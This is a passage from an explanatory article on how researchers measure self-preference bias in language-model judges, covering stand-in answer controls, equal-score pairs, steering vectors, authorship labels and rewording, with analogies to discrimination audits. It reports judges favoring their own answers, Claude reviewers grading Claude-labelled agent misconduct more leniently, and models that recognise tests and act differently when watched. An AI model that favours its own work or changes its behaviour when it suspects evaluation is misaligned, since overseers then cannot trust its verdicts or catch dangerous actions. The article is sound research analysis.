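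Monotonicity is easier to satisfy in pairwise judging than in lending. When the judge's answer has a chance R of being correct, the rival's has a chance of 1 − R, so the two distributions are mirror images with the same spread. If R follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the number of the judge's own answers at a chance r, divided by the number of rivals' answers at that chance, is

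(r / (1 − r))^(α − β).

This ratio always rises with r if α is larger than β, and always falls if α is smaller. The condition therefore holds for any beta distribution.

The test can fail when an audit mixes different kinds of questions. Take the judge whose rival can run code, and suppose its R is 0.05 in the 45 deciding pairs that involve arithmetic and 0.60 in the other 55. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge picks the rival in all 45 arithmetic pairs and is right 95% of the time. It picks itself in the other 55 and is right 60% of the time. A test on all 100 pairs would indicate favoritism, although the judge is fair. Testing arithmetic separately would prevent this false alarm, because the judge always picks the rival on arithmetic and itself on the rest, so neither group would have two success rates to compare.

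## Replacing the judge's answer with a matched one

Roytburg and colleagues compare a judge's votes for its own losing answers with its votes for stand-ins, which are losing answers from other models. If the judge favors the stand-ins just as strongly, authorship probably had little effect on its original votes.

### The control experiment

Let s(A, B) be the judge's vote probability for answer A over answer B, averaged over both orders. For each question on which the judge's own answer lost, the researchers calculate

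d = s(own answer, opponent's answer) − s(stand-in answer, opponent's answer).

A stand-in must have lost to the same opponent on the same question as the judge's answer did. If several models qualify, d is calculated from the judge's average vote across them. An answer key determines which answers lost on math, multiple-choice and programming tasks, and AI judges that aren't being tested do so on subjective tasks.

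The mean of d is the extra support that the judge gives to its own losing answers. A paired t-test then checks whether this could be chance:

t = (mean of d) / (standard deviation of d / √N),

where N is the number of questions. Here is an invented example with five questions.

| Question | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for stand-ins | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 30 |
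| 3 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 4 | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| 5 | 50% | 60% | −10 |
| Average | 70% | 60% | 10 |

Without the control, this judge seems to favor its own mistakes 70% of the time. But it also votes for other models' mistakes 60% of the time, so 60/70, or 86%, of the apparent self-preference has no clear link to authorship. That leaves 10 points. The standard deviation of d is 15.8, so t is 1.4. With five questions, t would have to exceed about 2.1 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the same pattern held over 50 questions, t would be about 5.

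The experiment covers only losing answers because those are where a judge can get votes it doesn't deserve. Roytburg and colleagues split a judge's total overstatement of its own win rate into two parts:

overstatement = (1 − a) × h − a × (1 − l).

Here a is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, h is its average vote for itself when its answer is worse, and l is its average vote for itself when its answer is better. The judge overstates its win rate by its unearned credit, (1 − a)h, minus its unrecognized merit, a(1 − l). If a is 0.9, h is 0.6 and l is 0.95, these are 6 points and 4.5 points, so the overstatement is only 1.5 points even though the judge often votes for its own worse answers. The control experiment measures how much of h comes from authorship.

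### What remained after the control

The team repeated four earlier studies with stand-ins added, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared for stand-ins. By our count, the remainder was significantly above zero in 28 of 54 combinations of judge and task, compared with about three expected by chance alone.

The results vary widely. In the table below, we calculated the votes for stand-ins by subtraction.

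| Judge | Task | Vote for own losing answer | Vote for stand-ins | Remainder | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Math | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General instructions | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 | 873 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 | 2,146 |
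| Llama-3.1-8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 | 2,341 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

We can reproduce the 89.6% average by taking each judge's percentage reduction in self-preference on each task and averaging the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries. Some of those reductions are above 100%, because the judge preferred the stand-ins to its own answers, and they offset cases where much of the self-preference remained. If we count them as 100%, the average is about 85%, so most of the measured self-preference still disappears.

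A percentage reduction is also a poor guide to how biased a judge is. In the table, the control removed 47% of Qwen2.5-32B's self-preference on general instructions and 69% of Qwen2.5-72B's on MMLU. Yet Qwen2.5-72B has the larger remainder, because it votes for wrong answers more often, whoever wrote them. The remainder in points is more useful for comparing judges, and it can change their order considerably. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest rates of voting for its own failed code but the highest remainder of the eleven judges.

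The strongest judges have the fewest cases. On tasks with an answer key, the two largest Qwen models had only 20 to 66 each. The math result for Qwen2.5-72B is statistically significant, but it comes from only 20 questions. A few errors in the answer key could change the measured effect, so I wouldn't rely much on its size.

### Are the stand-ins equally convincing?

The experiment treats two answers as matched if both lost, but one losing answer can be much more convincing than another. The judge from earlier believes 15% of 80 is 14 instead of 12. If the stand-in's answer is 1,200, the judge will probably reject it, and the vote will fall sharply even though the judge would have supported 14 from any model. The remainder therefore includes the judge's false belief in its own answer as well as any favoritism toward itself.

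Differences in ability could also distort the results. When a strong judge gets a question wrong, many of the models that fail with it are weaker, and their mistakes may be cruder, which would make the judge's remainder too high. Some of a weak judge's stand-ins come from stronger models, which would make its remainder too low. This may have happened with the news summaries, where GPT-4's stand-ins came from three newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. Those models may write better summaries than GPT-4 even when they lose, so I would not take GPT-4's negative remainder as evidence that it is biased against itself.

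Roytburg and colleagues reply that a much stronger model shares few failures with the judge and so rarely supplies the replacement answers. They found a correlation of 0.85 between judges' win rates and the average win rates of the models whose answers replaced theirs. This shows that the models were similar overall, but not that their losing answers were equally convincing.

An appendix contains two more direct checks. One uses only stand-ins that give the same wrong answer as the judge, so on a multiple-choice question the reasoning changes but the chosen letter does not. The other uses only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table gives the average remainder over math, MMLU and programming for four of the eleven judges, with standard errors.

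| Judge | All stand-ins | Same wrong answer | Two most similar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 ± 1.7 | +7.9 ± 2.5 | +7.9 ± 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 ± 1.7 | +11.8 ± 2.4 | +3.9 ± 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.4 ± 1.8 | +13.5 ± 2.3 | +2.1 ± 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −9.6 ± 1.6 | −9.1 ± 2.4 | −4.6 ± 2.2 |

If false belief in the final answer were the only cause, the middle column would be close to zero. It isn't for the three large models, so something else must contribute. This check also guards against errors in the answer key. If the key marks a judge's correct answer as wrong, a stand-in with the same answer is also correct, so the judge has equal reason to vote for both.

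The last column gives less support to the claim of self-preference. When the stand-ins come from models of similar ability, the remainders for Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B are no longer distinguishable from zero, and Gemma-2-9B's negative remainder is halved, as we would expect if differences in ability caused part of the original results. Only Qwen2.5-72B has a remainder of at least twice its standard error in all three columns. The appendix figures also differ from the main results. Gemma-2-27B, for example, has a negative average in the appendix but a positive remainder on all three tasks in the main results. Comparisons between the columns are therefore more reliable than the exact numbers.

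The same-answer check also has gaps. Two models can choose the same wrong letter for different reasons, and the judge may find its own reasoning more convincing because it shares the misconceptions behind it. The judge may also favor its own wording because it is familiar. For programs, the meaning of "the same wrong answer" is unclear, since two failed programs rarely fail in exactly the same way. The team reports this check only for tasks with an answer key, not for subjective ones, where losing answers probably vary most in quality.

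Stand-ins from the judge's own model family could cause an error in the other direction. If a Qwen judge favors all Qwen models, a Qwen stand-in will get some of the same favoritism, and the control will subtract it. Leaving out these stand-ins changed the average difference by only about 0.3 points.

The team also measured the entropy of the judge's votes, which is highest when a vote is evenly split and zero when the judge is certain. A judge's average entropy was similar for its own losing answers and for stand-ins, with a correlation of 0.85 across experiments. They take this as further evidence that uncertainty, rather than self-preference, drives the votes. However, entropy doesn't show which answer the judge favors. A judge that votes for its own losing answers with probability 0.8 and for stand-ins with probability 0.2 has the same entropy in both cases, despite its strong self-preference.

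### Pairs with nearly equal scores

The two answers that the judge compares can also be matched in quality. If they are equally good, a fair judge has no reason to choose its own more than half the time. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models this way on 100 everyday requests.

Two models that weren't being tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 responses from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers averaged the scores and treated two responses as equal if they differed by no more than 0.25. For example, when asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their responses scored 9.25 and 9.375 respectively.

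Each judge then compared its own response with the equal ones, in both orders. The first measure, ρ, is the share of pairs in which it picked itself both times. For a baseline, the judge also compared equal responses from two other models. The researchers designated one of the two as the target and measured how often the judge picked it both times. The bias score is

β = ρ − baseline.

| Judge | Picked itself in both orders | Baseline | β, in points |
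|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models significantly favored themselves, nine significantly favored others, and three did neither. A score near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B almost never gave the same verdict in both orders, so it had little chance to show any preference. Yang and colleagues therefore gave every judge 100 more pairs in which one response had scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other. Thirteen models picked the better response at least 80% of the time, while Llama-3.2-3B picked it 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Of the thirteen, six had a β above 8 points, four were below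 −8, and three were in between.

I don't think subtracting the baseline removes general preferences for style and length, although the researchers say it does. The baseline counts every pair of other models twice, with each response as the target once. If the judge always prefers the longer response, it picks the target in exactly one of the two cases. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, regardless of which style or length it prefers, and can never exceed 50%. A judge that prefers long responses and also writes the longest ones would pick itself nearly every time and get a β of almost 50 points, even if it didn't favor responses for being its own. The baseline usefully corrects for inconsistent verdicts, but a high β could still come from a preference for style or length.

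The scores used for matching are also noisy. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same response, more than twice the margin for calling two responses equal. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the responses by quality. Their groupings agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs, which is good for deliberately difficult cases but still means they disagreed on about a fifth of them.

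When two responses are matched on noisy scores, the stronger model's response is probably better, for the same reason that the bank from earlier treated identical files differently. Suppose model A's responses average 9 and model B's average 8, and the best estimate of a response's quality gives its score a weight of two thirds and its model's average a weight of one third. If both models score 8.5 on some question, the best estimate for A's response is 2/3 × 8.5 + 1/3 × 9 = 8.67, and the best estimate for B's is 8.33. A judge that measures quality more accurately than the scores do should prefer A's response, so judge A would seem to favor itself and judge B would seem to favor others. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's average quality and its bias score, so this can't be the main explanation for their results, but it may affect individual judges.

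### Why equal averages are not enough

In a matched-pair audit of hiring, researchers send employers pairs of job applications that are identical except for, say, the race suggested by the name, and attribute any difference in responses to discrimination. Heckman (1998) warned in *Detecting Discrimination* that such audits can find discrimination where there is none and miss it where it exists.

The most troubling version of this objection comes from a 1993 paper by Heckman and Siegelman. Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, explains that it applies even if the two groups have the same average on everything, measured and unmeasured. It is enough that the unmeasured traits vary more in one group. If an employer interviews everyone whose total quality reaches a threshold, and the unmeasured part follows a bell curve centered on zero, then

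chance of an interview = Φ((measured quality − threshold) / σ),

where σ is the spread of the unmeasured part and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Suppose the threshold is 70, and σ is 10 for one group and 5 for the other. The employer treats both groups alike.

| Measured quality of both applicants | Interviews for the group with spread 10 | Interviews for the group with spread 5 |
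|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16% | 2% |
| 80 | 84% | 98% |

When applications are weak, only people with exceptional unmeasured qualities reach the threshold, and the more varied group has more of them. That group also has more people with serious hidden weaknesses, who are the only ones to fall short when applications are strong. The auditor would therefore find discrimination against the less varied group if the applications were weak, and against the more varied group if they were strong.

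Neumark's solution is to vary the measured quality. The formula implies that a better application makes less difference in the group with the larger spread. In an American study, better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black-sounding names. If better résumés signal the same improvement in both groups, the auditor can use this difference to estimate the relative spreads and correct for them. The correction fails if employers value the same qualification differently depending on race. An auditor who varies several qualifications can partly check for this, because a difference in spread should shrink all their effects by the same proportion.

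The control experiment compares the judge's own losing answers with the stand-ins. Suppose the two groups are equally convincing on average, but the stand-ins vary more because they come from several models. Against a strong opponent, losing answers usually look worse than the opponent's, so the more varied stand-ins would win more votes than the judge's own answers. Against a weak opponent, whose right answers may be badly explained, losing answers often look better, so the judge's own answers would win more votes.

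The opponents' strength therefore serves the same purpose as Neumark's varying résumés, and the published results allow a rough check. If spread were the only difference, the vote shares for the judge's own wrong answers and for the stand-ins would always be on the same side of 50%. When Qwen2.5-72B judged MMLU answers against Phi-3.5's, its average vote was 71% for its own wrong answers and 37% for the stand-ins. It also gave its own wrong answers more support than the stand-ins against all seven opponents, strong and weak, while a difference in spread should have reversed the order for some of them. So unequal spread doesn't explain this judge's remainder, although a difference in average plausibility still might.

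The equal-score design has a similar weakness. A judge may find its own response more distinctive than other models' responses, and so give more consistent verdicts on pairs that include it. It would then pick itself in both orders more often and also reject itself in both orders more often, but β includes only the cases where it picks itself. This can't explain LongCat's result, because a judge with no preference can't pick itself in both orders more than half the time. It could explain the results for Grok-3-Mini, at 49.9%, and several other judges near 50%. An auditor could settle the question by also reporting how often each judge rejected itself in both orders.

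### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

The evidence that reasoning lowers harmful self-preference comes from Chen and colleagues. They tested five judges without reasoning and with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, then tested five related models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. With ordinary reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B's harmful self-preference rate on math fell from 57% to 19%. Long reasoning made the largest difference on programming tasks, where the rate was 50% for Qwen2.5-32B and 5% for the related reasoning model. However, the reasoning model gives different answers and makes different mistakes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

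Even a real drop in the rate wouldn't show that self-preference had fallen, because a judge that checks each step will catch more mistakes in every model's answers, including its own. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with stand-ins for the judge's answers, and describe the benefits of reasoning as inconsistent. Here are our averages for the five judges that both studies tested, first without reasoning and then with ordinary reasoning.

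| Task | Harmful self-preference rate (Chen) | Vote for own wrong answer (Roytburg) | Remainder after stand-ins (Roytburg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 50% → 29% | 38% → 37% | 2 → 9 points |
| MMLU | 66% → 54% | 56% → 60% | 13 → 3 points |
| Programming | 52% → 32% | 31% → 29% | 5 → 2 points |

The studies disagree even before the control is applied. Chen and colleagues found large drops on all three tasks, while Roytburg and colleagues found almost no change in how often judges supported their own wrong answers. Ties may partly explain this. If reasoning leads a judge to declare a tie instead of voting for its own answer, Chen's rate falls, even though the judge still hasn't identified the better answer.

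The last column is more encouraging about reasoning than Roytburg and colleagues' summary. With reasoning, the remainder fell for all five judges on MMLU and for four of five on programming. On math it rose for three, most of all for Qwen2.5-14B, from −3 to 18 points. But the runs with reasoning included many more cases, such as 887 instead of 145 for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, so the two sets of results don't cover the same cases. Running each judge with and without reasoning on the same pairs and stand-ins would show more clearly whether reasoning helps.

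Yang and colleagues also found that asking for reasoning first sometimes raised their bias score slightly. The version of Qwen3-235B that always reasons scored 12.4 points and the ordinary version 9.0, a difference small enough to be chance. A structured format worked better. In it, the judge picks the better response separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decides. This lowered the bias of four highly biased judges by an average of 31.5%, though LongCat's fell by 70%.

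### Changing the judge's internal activity

Researchers can use activation steering to try to remove self-preference by changing a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent a text at each layer. They add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer while the model runs. This pushes the model's behavior in a particular direction without retraining it.

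In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B as it compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other developers decided by majority vote which summary was better. The researchers made one kind of vector by subtracting the judge's average activations over biased verdicts from its average over unbiased ones. They made another by optimizing a vector to make the judge switch its biased votes. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the model itself.

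The table shows how many of the judge's original votes each method reversed when the vectors came from prompts that hid authorship. An ideal method would reverse 100% in the first column and none in the others.

| Method | Unwarranted votes for itself | Warranted votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimized vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
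| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Both vectors removed almost all the unwarranted votes, but they also reversed many correct ones. The averaged vector had nearly the same effect on the judge's votes for itself as an instruction to always pick the other model. Suppose that, of 100 votes, 50 are warranted votes for itself, 20 are unwarranted votes for itself, and 30 are correct votes for the rival, so the judge is right 80 times. It would be right about 49 times with the averaged vector and about 61 times with the optimized one. Fine-tuning corrects only half the unwarranted votes, but would leave the judge right about 82 times.

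Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that the model may represent warranted and unwarranted self-preference differently, so that a single vector can't separate them. It's also possible that the vectors don't target self-preference and simply make the judge change its verdict. The experiment didn't use stand-ins, but adding them could help tell these explanations apart. If a vector reduces votes for another model's losing summaries as much as votes for the judge's own, it isn't acting on authorship.

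## Changing or hiding the author

Stand-in answers change the text the judge reads. An auditor can also keep an answer's content fixed and change what the judge can tell about its author, by adding a label or rewording the answer in a less familiar style. Researchers have studied discrimination by employers and the police in much the same way.

### Résumés with new names and traffic stops after dark

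In the American résumé study that Neumark reanalyzed, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names about one and a half times as often as those with Black-sounding names. The researchers invented the applicants and assigned the names at random, so differences in the résumés can't explain the gap. The experiment isolates the effect of the name but doesn't show why employers reacted to it. They may dislike Black applicants, expect less of them, or be reacting to the social class that some names suggest.

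This design is easier to use on AI judges than on people. An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would get suspicious, but a judge model normally keeps no memory between runs, so an auditor can show it the same answer under both labels and compare the scores.

Nobody can assign race to drivers at random, but darkness makes race harder to see. In 2006, Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway proposed comparing the drivers police stop in daylight with those stopped after dark. If officers single out Black drivers by sight, Black drivers should make up a smaller share of stops after dark. Different people drive at noon and at midnight, so the comparison uses the same clock time in different seasons. At 6:30 p.m., it is light in June and dark in December. If Black drivers accounted for 30% of stops at that time in June and 24% in December, an auditor would suspect profiling.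 Grogger and Ridgeway found little evidence of it in Oakland, California.

Comparing traffic stops made in daylight and after dark can miss racial discrimination. Street lights let officers see some drivers at night, and the make of a car or the neighborhood can suggest the driver's race at any hour. Rewording an AI's answer has a similar weakness, because the judge may still recognize the author from other clues.

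| Method | What it isolates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or swapping labels | The reaction to a stated author | The judge may doubt the label or notice the test |
| Rewording an answer | The effect of a recognizable style | Rewording can change quality, and opinions can still reveal the author |
| Having several models write up the same facts | The preference for one model's writing | Some models may simply write better |

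None of these methods shows whether a judge is right when it favors itself without labels. That still requires a ground truth.

### From self-recognition to anonymous labels

Early work on authorship tested whether models could recognize their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned models to change how well they recognized their own summaries, and found that self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. They took this as evidence that recognition causes self-preference. However, a model may also identify a text as its own because it agrees with the text or rates it highly. Recognition and self-preference would then rise together even if recognition were not the cause.

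Labels avoid this problem because the auditor controls them. But one 2025 study used the names of real models as labels, and "Claude" raised scores while "Gemini" lowered them. When Claude scores a text higher because it has Claude's name on it, it may be favoring itself or responding to Claude's reputation. Other judges also scored texts labeled "Claude" higher, which suggests that reputation mattered. The texts were blog posts written by the models themselves, so style could also have influenced the scores.

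Chae and colleagues dealt with both problems in their story-element experiment. The models chose from ready-made sentences, which removed differences in wording, and the labels didn't name any model.

### Ten judges without labels

Every judge first scored all 300 selections three times without labels, for a total of 9,000 runs. The criteria were originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on each other, and whether they added up to a story worth telling.

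A simple program that compared the selections with each other still identified the right model 51% of the time, versus 10% for guessing. A judge could therefore in principle have recognized its own taste in stories.

Seven judges scored their own selections higher than others, but the difference was statistically significant only for Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Grok 4.3 and the smaller of two Qwen models scored their own selections significantly lower. The differences also varied widely by criterion, which the overall averages don't show. Kimi scored its own selections 2.3 points higher than others on coherence but 1.0 point lower on originality.

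To separate self-preference from quality, the researchers fitted a regression that can be written as

score = average + judge's leniency + selecting model's quality + this selection's quality + β × (1 if the selection is the judge's own) + error.

β is the extra credit that judges give themselves. This is the estimate that fell from 0.18 points to almost zero without the two judges that barely distinguished between selections, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3.

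A judge whose scores barely reflect quality can appear to prefer its own selections. Suppose a judge gives every selection a 6, and the other judges rate its own selections two points below average. The regression predicts a 4 for those selections, so the extra two points count as self-preference, even though the judge has only failed to detect that its selections are weak.

The near-zero result is an average, so it doesn't show that each judge was fair. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges but let self-preference vary between them, the average was still 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.44. The standard deviation between judges was 0.41. If the judges' biases followed a bell curve, about one in six would overrate their own selections by 0.6 points or more, and others would underrate theirs. An auditor who plans to use a particular judge needs the estimate for that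 judge.

### What the labels changed

For the label test, the researchers chose 40 pairs of selections per judge. Each pair contained one of the judge's own selections and one from another model. The judge's earlier scores for the two differed by no more than 0.25 points overall and one point on any criterion. The judge then scored each selection separately under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model".

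The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points relative to the "other" label. The increase was larger for originality (0.53) than for coherence (0.29), perhaps because contradictions between story elements are easier to check than originality is.

Comparing these scores with the earlier scores from the test without labels shows whether a judge was rewarding itself or penalizing others. We calculated the last column ourselves.

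| Judge | Own minus others' selections, no labels | Change with "own" label | Change with "other" label | Gap between labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
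| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |

Six judges raised scores for selections labeled "own" and lowered them for selections labeled "other." Claude and DeepSeek only raised scores for the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them for the "other" label. An auditor who compared only "own"-labeled and unlabeled runs would have concluded that authorship didn't affect GPT-5.5's scores.

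A judge's reaction to labels also tells us little about how it scores its own work without them. Across the ten judges, we calculate a correlation of −0.14 between the first and last columns of numbers. Qwen3.6-35B rated its own selections least favorably of the ten when they were unlabeled, but reacted most strongly to the labels. The first column isn't adjusted for quality, and ten judges are too few for a precise correlation. Even so, a test with labels can't replace a test without them.

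Story elements are an unusual thing to judge, so the team repeated the label test on research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and a model that wasn't one of the judges rewrote them in a uniform style. On a scale of 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Relative to the length of the scale, the overall effect was about a third as large as for story elements. Simple favoritism doesn't easily explain the drop in feasibility. Judges may associate their own proposals with ambition, which would make them seem both more exciting and less practical.

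These results matter most for systems that reveal authorship by design. When a model drafts, criticizes and revises an answer in one conversation, the conversation history shows that it wrote the draft. Moving the draft to a new conversation without a label would remove that cue, although the judge would still see its own style and reasoning.

### Does Claude go easier on Claude?

Anthropic often uses Claude models to review what other Claude models have done, so a lenient reviewer could hide dangerous behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a test for this problem. The reviewer reads records of an AI agent doing simulated tasks and scores how safely the agent behaved. In some records, the agent does something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The prompt attributes the record either to Claude or to another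 leading model.

A small Claude model that was not among the reviewers actually produced every record, so the reviewers could not recognize their own work. The test therefore measures only their reaction to the label.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when the label was "Claude", especially if its instructions also included a reminder that it was Claude. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favored Claude in three of four versions of the test. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was less than 0.1 points and not statistically significant.

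These effects are small, but a small average can hide a larger effect on the records that matter. If a reviewer gave 90% of the records the same score under either label and gave the other 10% two extra points when the label was "Claude", the average difference would be 0.2. Those 10% could be the records with borderline misconduct, where two points might decide whether a person investigates. For safety reviews, the most useful figure is the label effect on the records in which the agent misbehaved.

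The test might also understate the effect of a believable label. A Claude model produced all the records, so the label naming another model was always false. A reviewer that recognized Claude's habits might disregard that label and be equally lenient in both conditions.

A judge can also pass a label test and still misjudge models that reason as it does. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 grade how well Mythos Preview followed Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic cited an earlier self-preference test as a reason not to expect a large bias, but acknowledged that a model might get good grades because it reasons like its grader. Suppose both models think an agent may delete a user's old backups without asking. The grader will approve the deletion whichever model is named on the record, so the label test will show no effect even though the verdict is wrong.

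Newer models may also recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, during an automated safety audit. In 43% of the records, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made, as cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. The audit covered many behaviors besides self-preference, but a prompt that mentions a record's author for no obvious reason could easily reveal the purpose of a label test, and a model might then grade more evenly than it normally would.

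### Choosing between options with a name attached

Anthropic has also tested self-preference with Bloom, a tool that uses AI models to invent scenarios, run them on a target model and grade the results. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 models from several developers. In a typical scenario, the target has to pick the best of several research abstracts of similar quality, one of which is supposedly its own. Claude Opus 4.1 then grades how strongly the target favored itself, from 1 to 10. The main measure is the share of scenarios graded 7 or higher.

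This share needs a baseline. An unbiased model choosing among four equally good abstracts will pick the one with its own name on it 25% of the time, and the grader may count some of those choices as self-preference. An auditor can correct for this by moving the name from one abstract to another and checking whether the choice follows it. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to this by measuring how much more often a model chose an option when it was linked to the model's identity.

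Although they use different measures, both methods put four Claude models in the same order, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Sonnet 4.5 also showed the least self-preference in nearly every variation of the Bloom test, but the order of the other three changed considerably with how much the evaluating model reasoned.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed less self-preference when it reasoned more, with the largest drop between medium and high effort. The drop came from the model more often pointing out its conflict of interest and declining to judge its own option, not from choosing more evenly. That is reasonable in a conversation, but a leaderboard or a training process needs a verdict, so its developers would have to find another judge.

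Gupta and colleagues also found some evidence that test awareness hides self-preference. Sonnet 4.5 tended to get lower self-preference grades in scenarios it recognized as tests. When the researchers removed those scenarios, along with unrealistic and invalid ones, the measured rate rose slightly.

### Rewording answers to hide the author

Label tests add information about the author, while rewording is meant to remove it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* tested rewording on five judges, using multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each answer was a choice with a short explanation. The study used only deciding pairs and counted only verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

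On these pairs, DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73%, although its answers were correct in only 66%. The judges also had to identify their own answer in a separate prompt. When a judge's own answer was wrong, the correlation between claiming the answer and voting for it was 0.63.

The researchers then had another model replace two words in each judge's explanation with synonyms. The judges recognized their own answers less often and voted less often for their own wrong answers.

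Clumsy synonyms could have caused the same drop by making the answers worse, so the researchers checked for a loss of quality. People compared 500 original and reworded examples and found them equal. The researchers also showed the reworded answers to judges that hadn't written them, and those judges' votes changed much less. A loss of quality should have affected all judges about equally, so this is good evidence that the edits mainly disguised the author.

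The size of the improvement is harder to interpret because the study dropped inconsistent verdicts. Suppose a judge's own answer is wrong in 100 pairs, and it votes for the rival in 40 and for itself in 60. If rewording makes 20 of the 60 votes for itself inconsistent, its measured accuracy rises from 40% to 50% (40 out of 80), even though it picks no more correct answers than before. An auditor should also report the inconsistent verdicts and, as with steering vectors, check that the change doesn't reverse correct votes.

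A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. The researchers had each judge paraphrase its rival's explanation, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. The judges became better at identifying their own answers and favored their own mistakes more. If style were the only cause of self-preference, the paraphrasing should have removed it.

The likely reason is that the judge can still tell which answer it agrees with. Once both explanations are in the same style, they differ only in the answer they support, and a judge that chose option B when it answered will tend to choose B again. This also supports the doubt about self-recognition, since a model asked which answer is its own can pick the one it agrees with. Alternatively, the paraphrases may have been weaker than the originals. A model that has misunderstood a story may paraphrase an explanation of the correct answer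 poorly, even when told to preserve the meaning.

To compare the influence of style and opinion, the researchers swapped the explanations, so each judge saw the rival's correct choice with an explanation the judge had written, and its own wrong choice with an explanation the rival had written. The three stronger judges became more likely to vote for the correct choice, while the two weaker judges voted more often for their own wrong choice. Familiar writing may have outweighed the stronger judges' original opinion, or these judges may have written more convincing arguments for the correct choice than their rivals did.

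Programs allow a stricter check because a computer can verify that a rewritten version still works. In the study, two Llama models judged their own code after a style change that didn't affect the results of any supplied test. Both recognized their code less often and judged more accurately when their own solution was wrong. Getting the same test results rules out most differences in correctness, though the two versions may not be equally readable.

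### The same résumé by different writers

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang had several models write new summaries for real people's résumés. The same models then compared unlabeled versions of each candidate's summary, and generally preferred their own to those written by humans or other models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés.

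This design holds the candidate's qualifications constant and changes only the writing, so it can't show by itself whether the judge prefers its own style or just clearer prose. An auditor could separate the two by having several judges compare the same pair of versions, as in the study of four model families.

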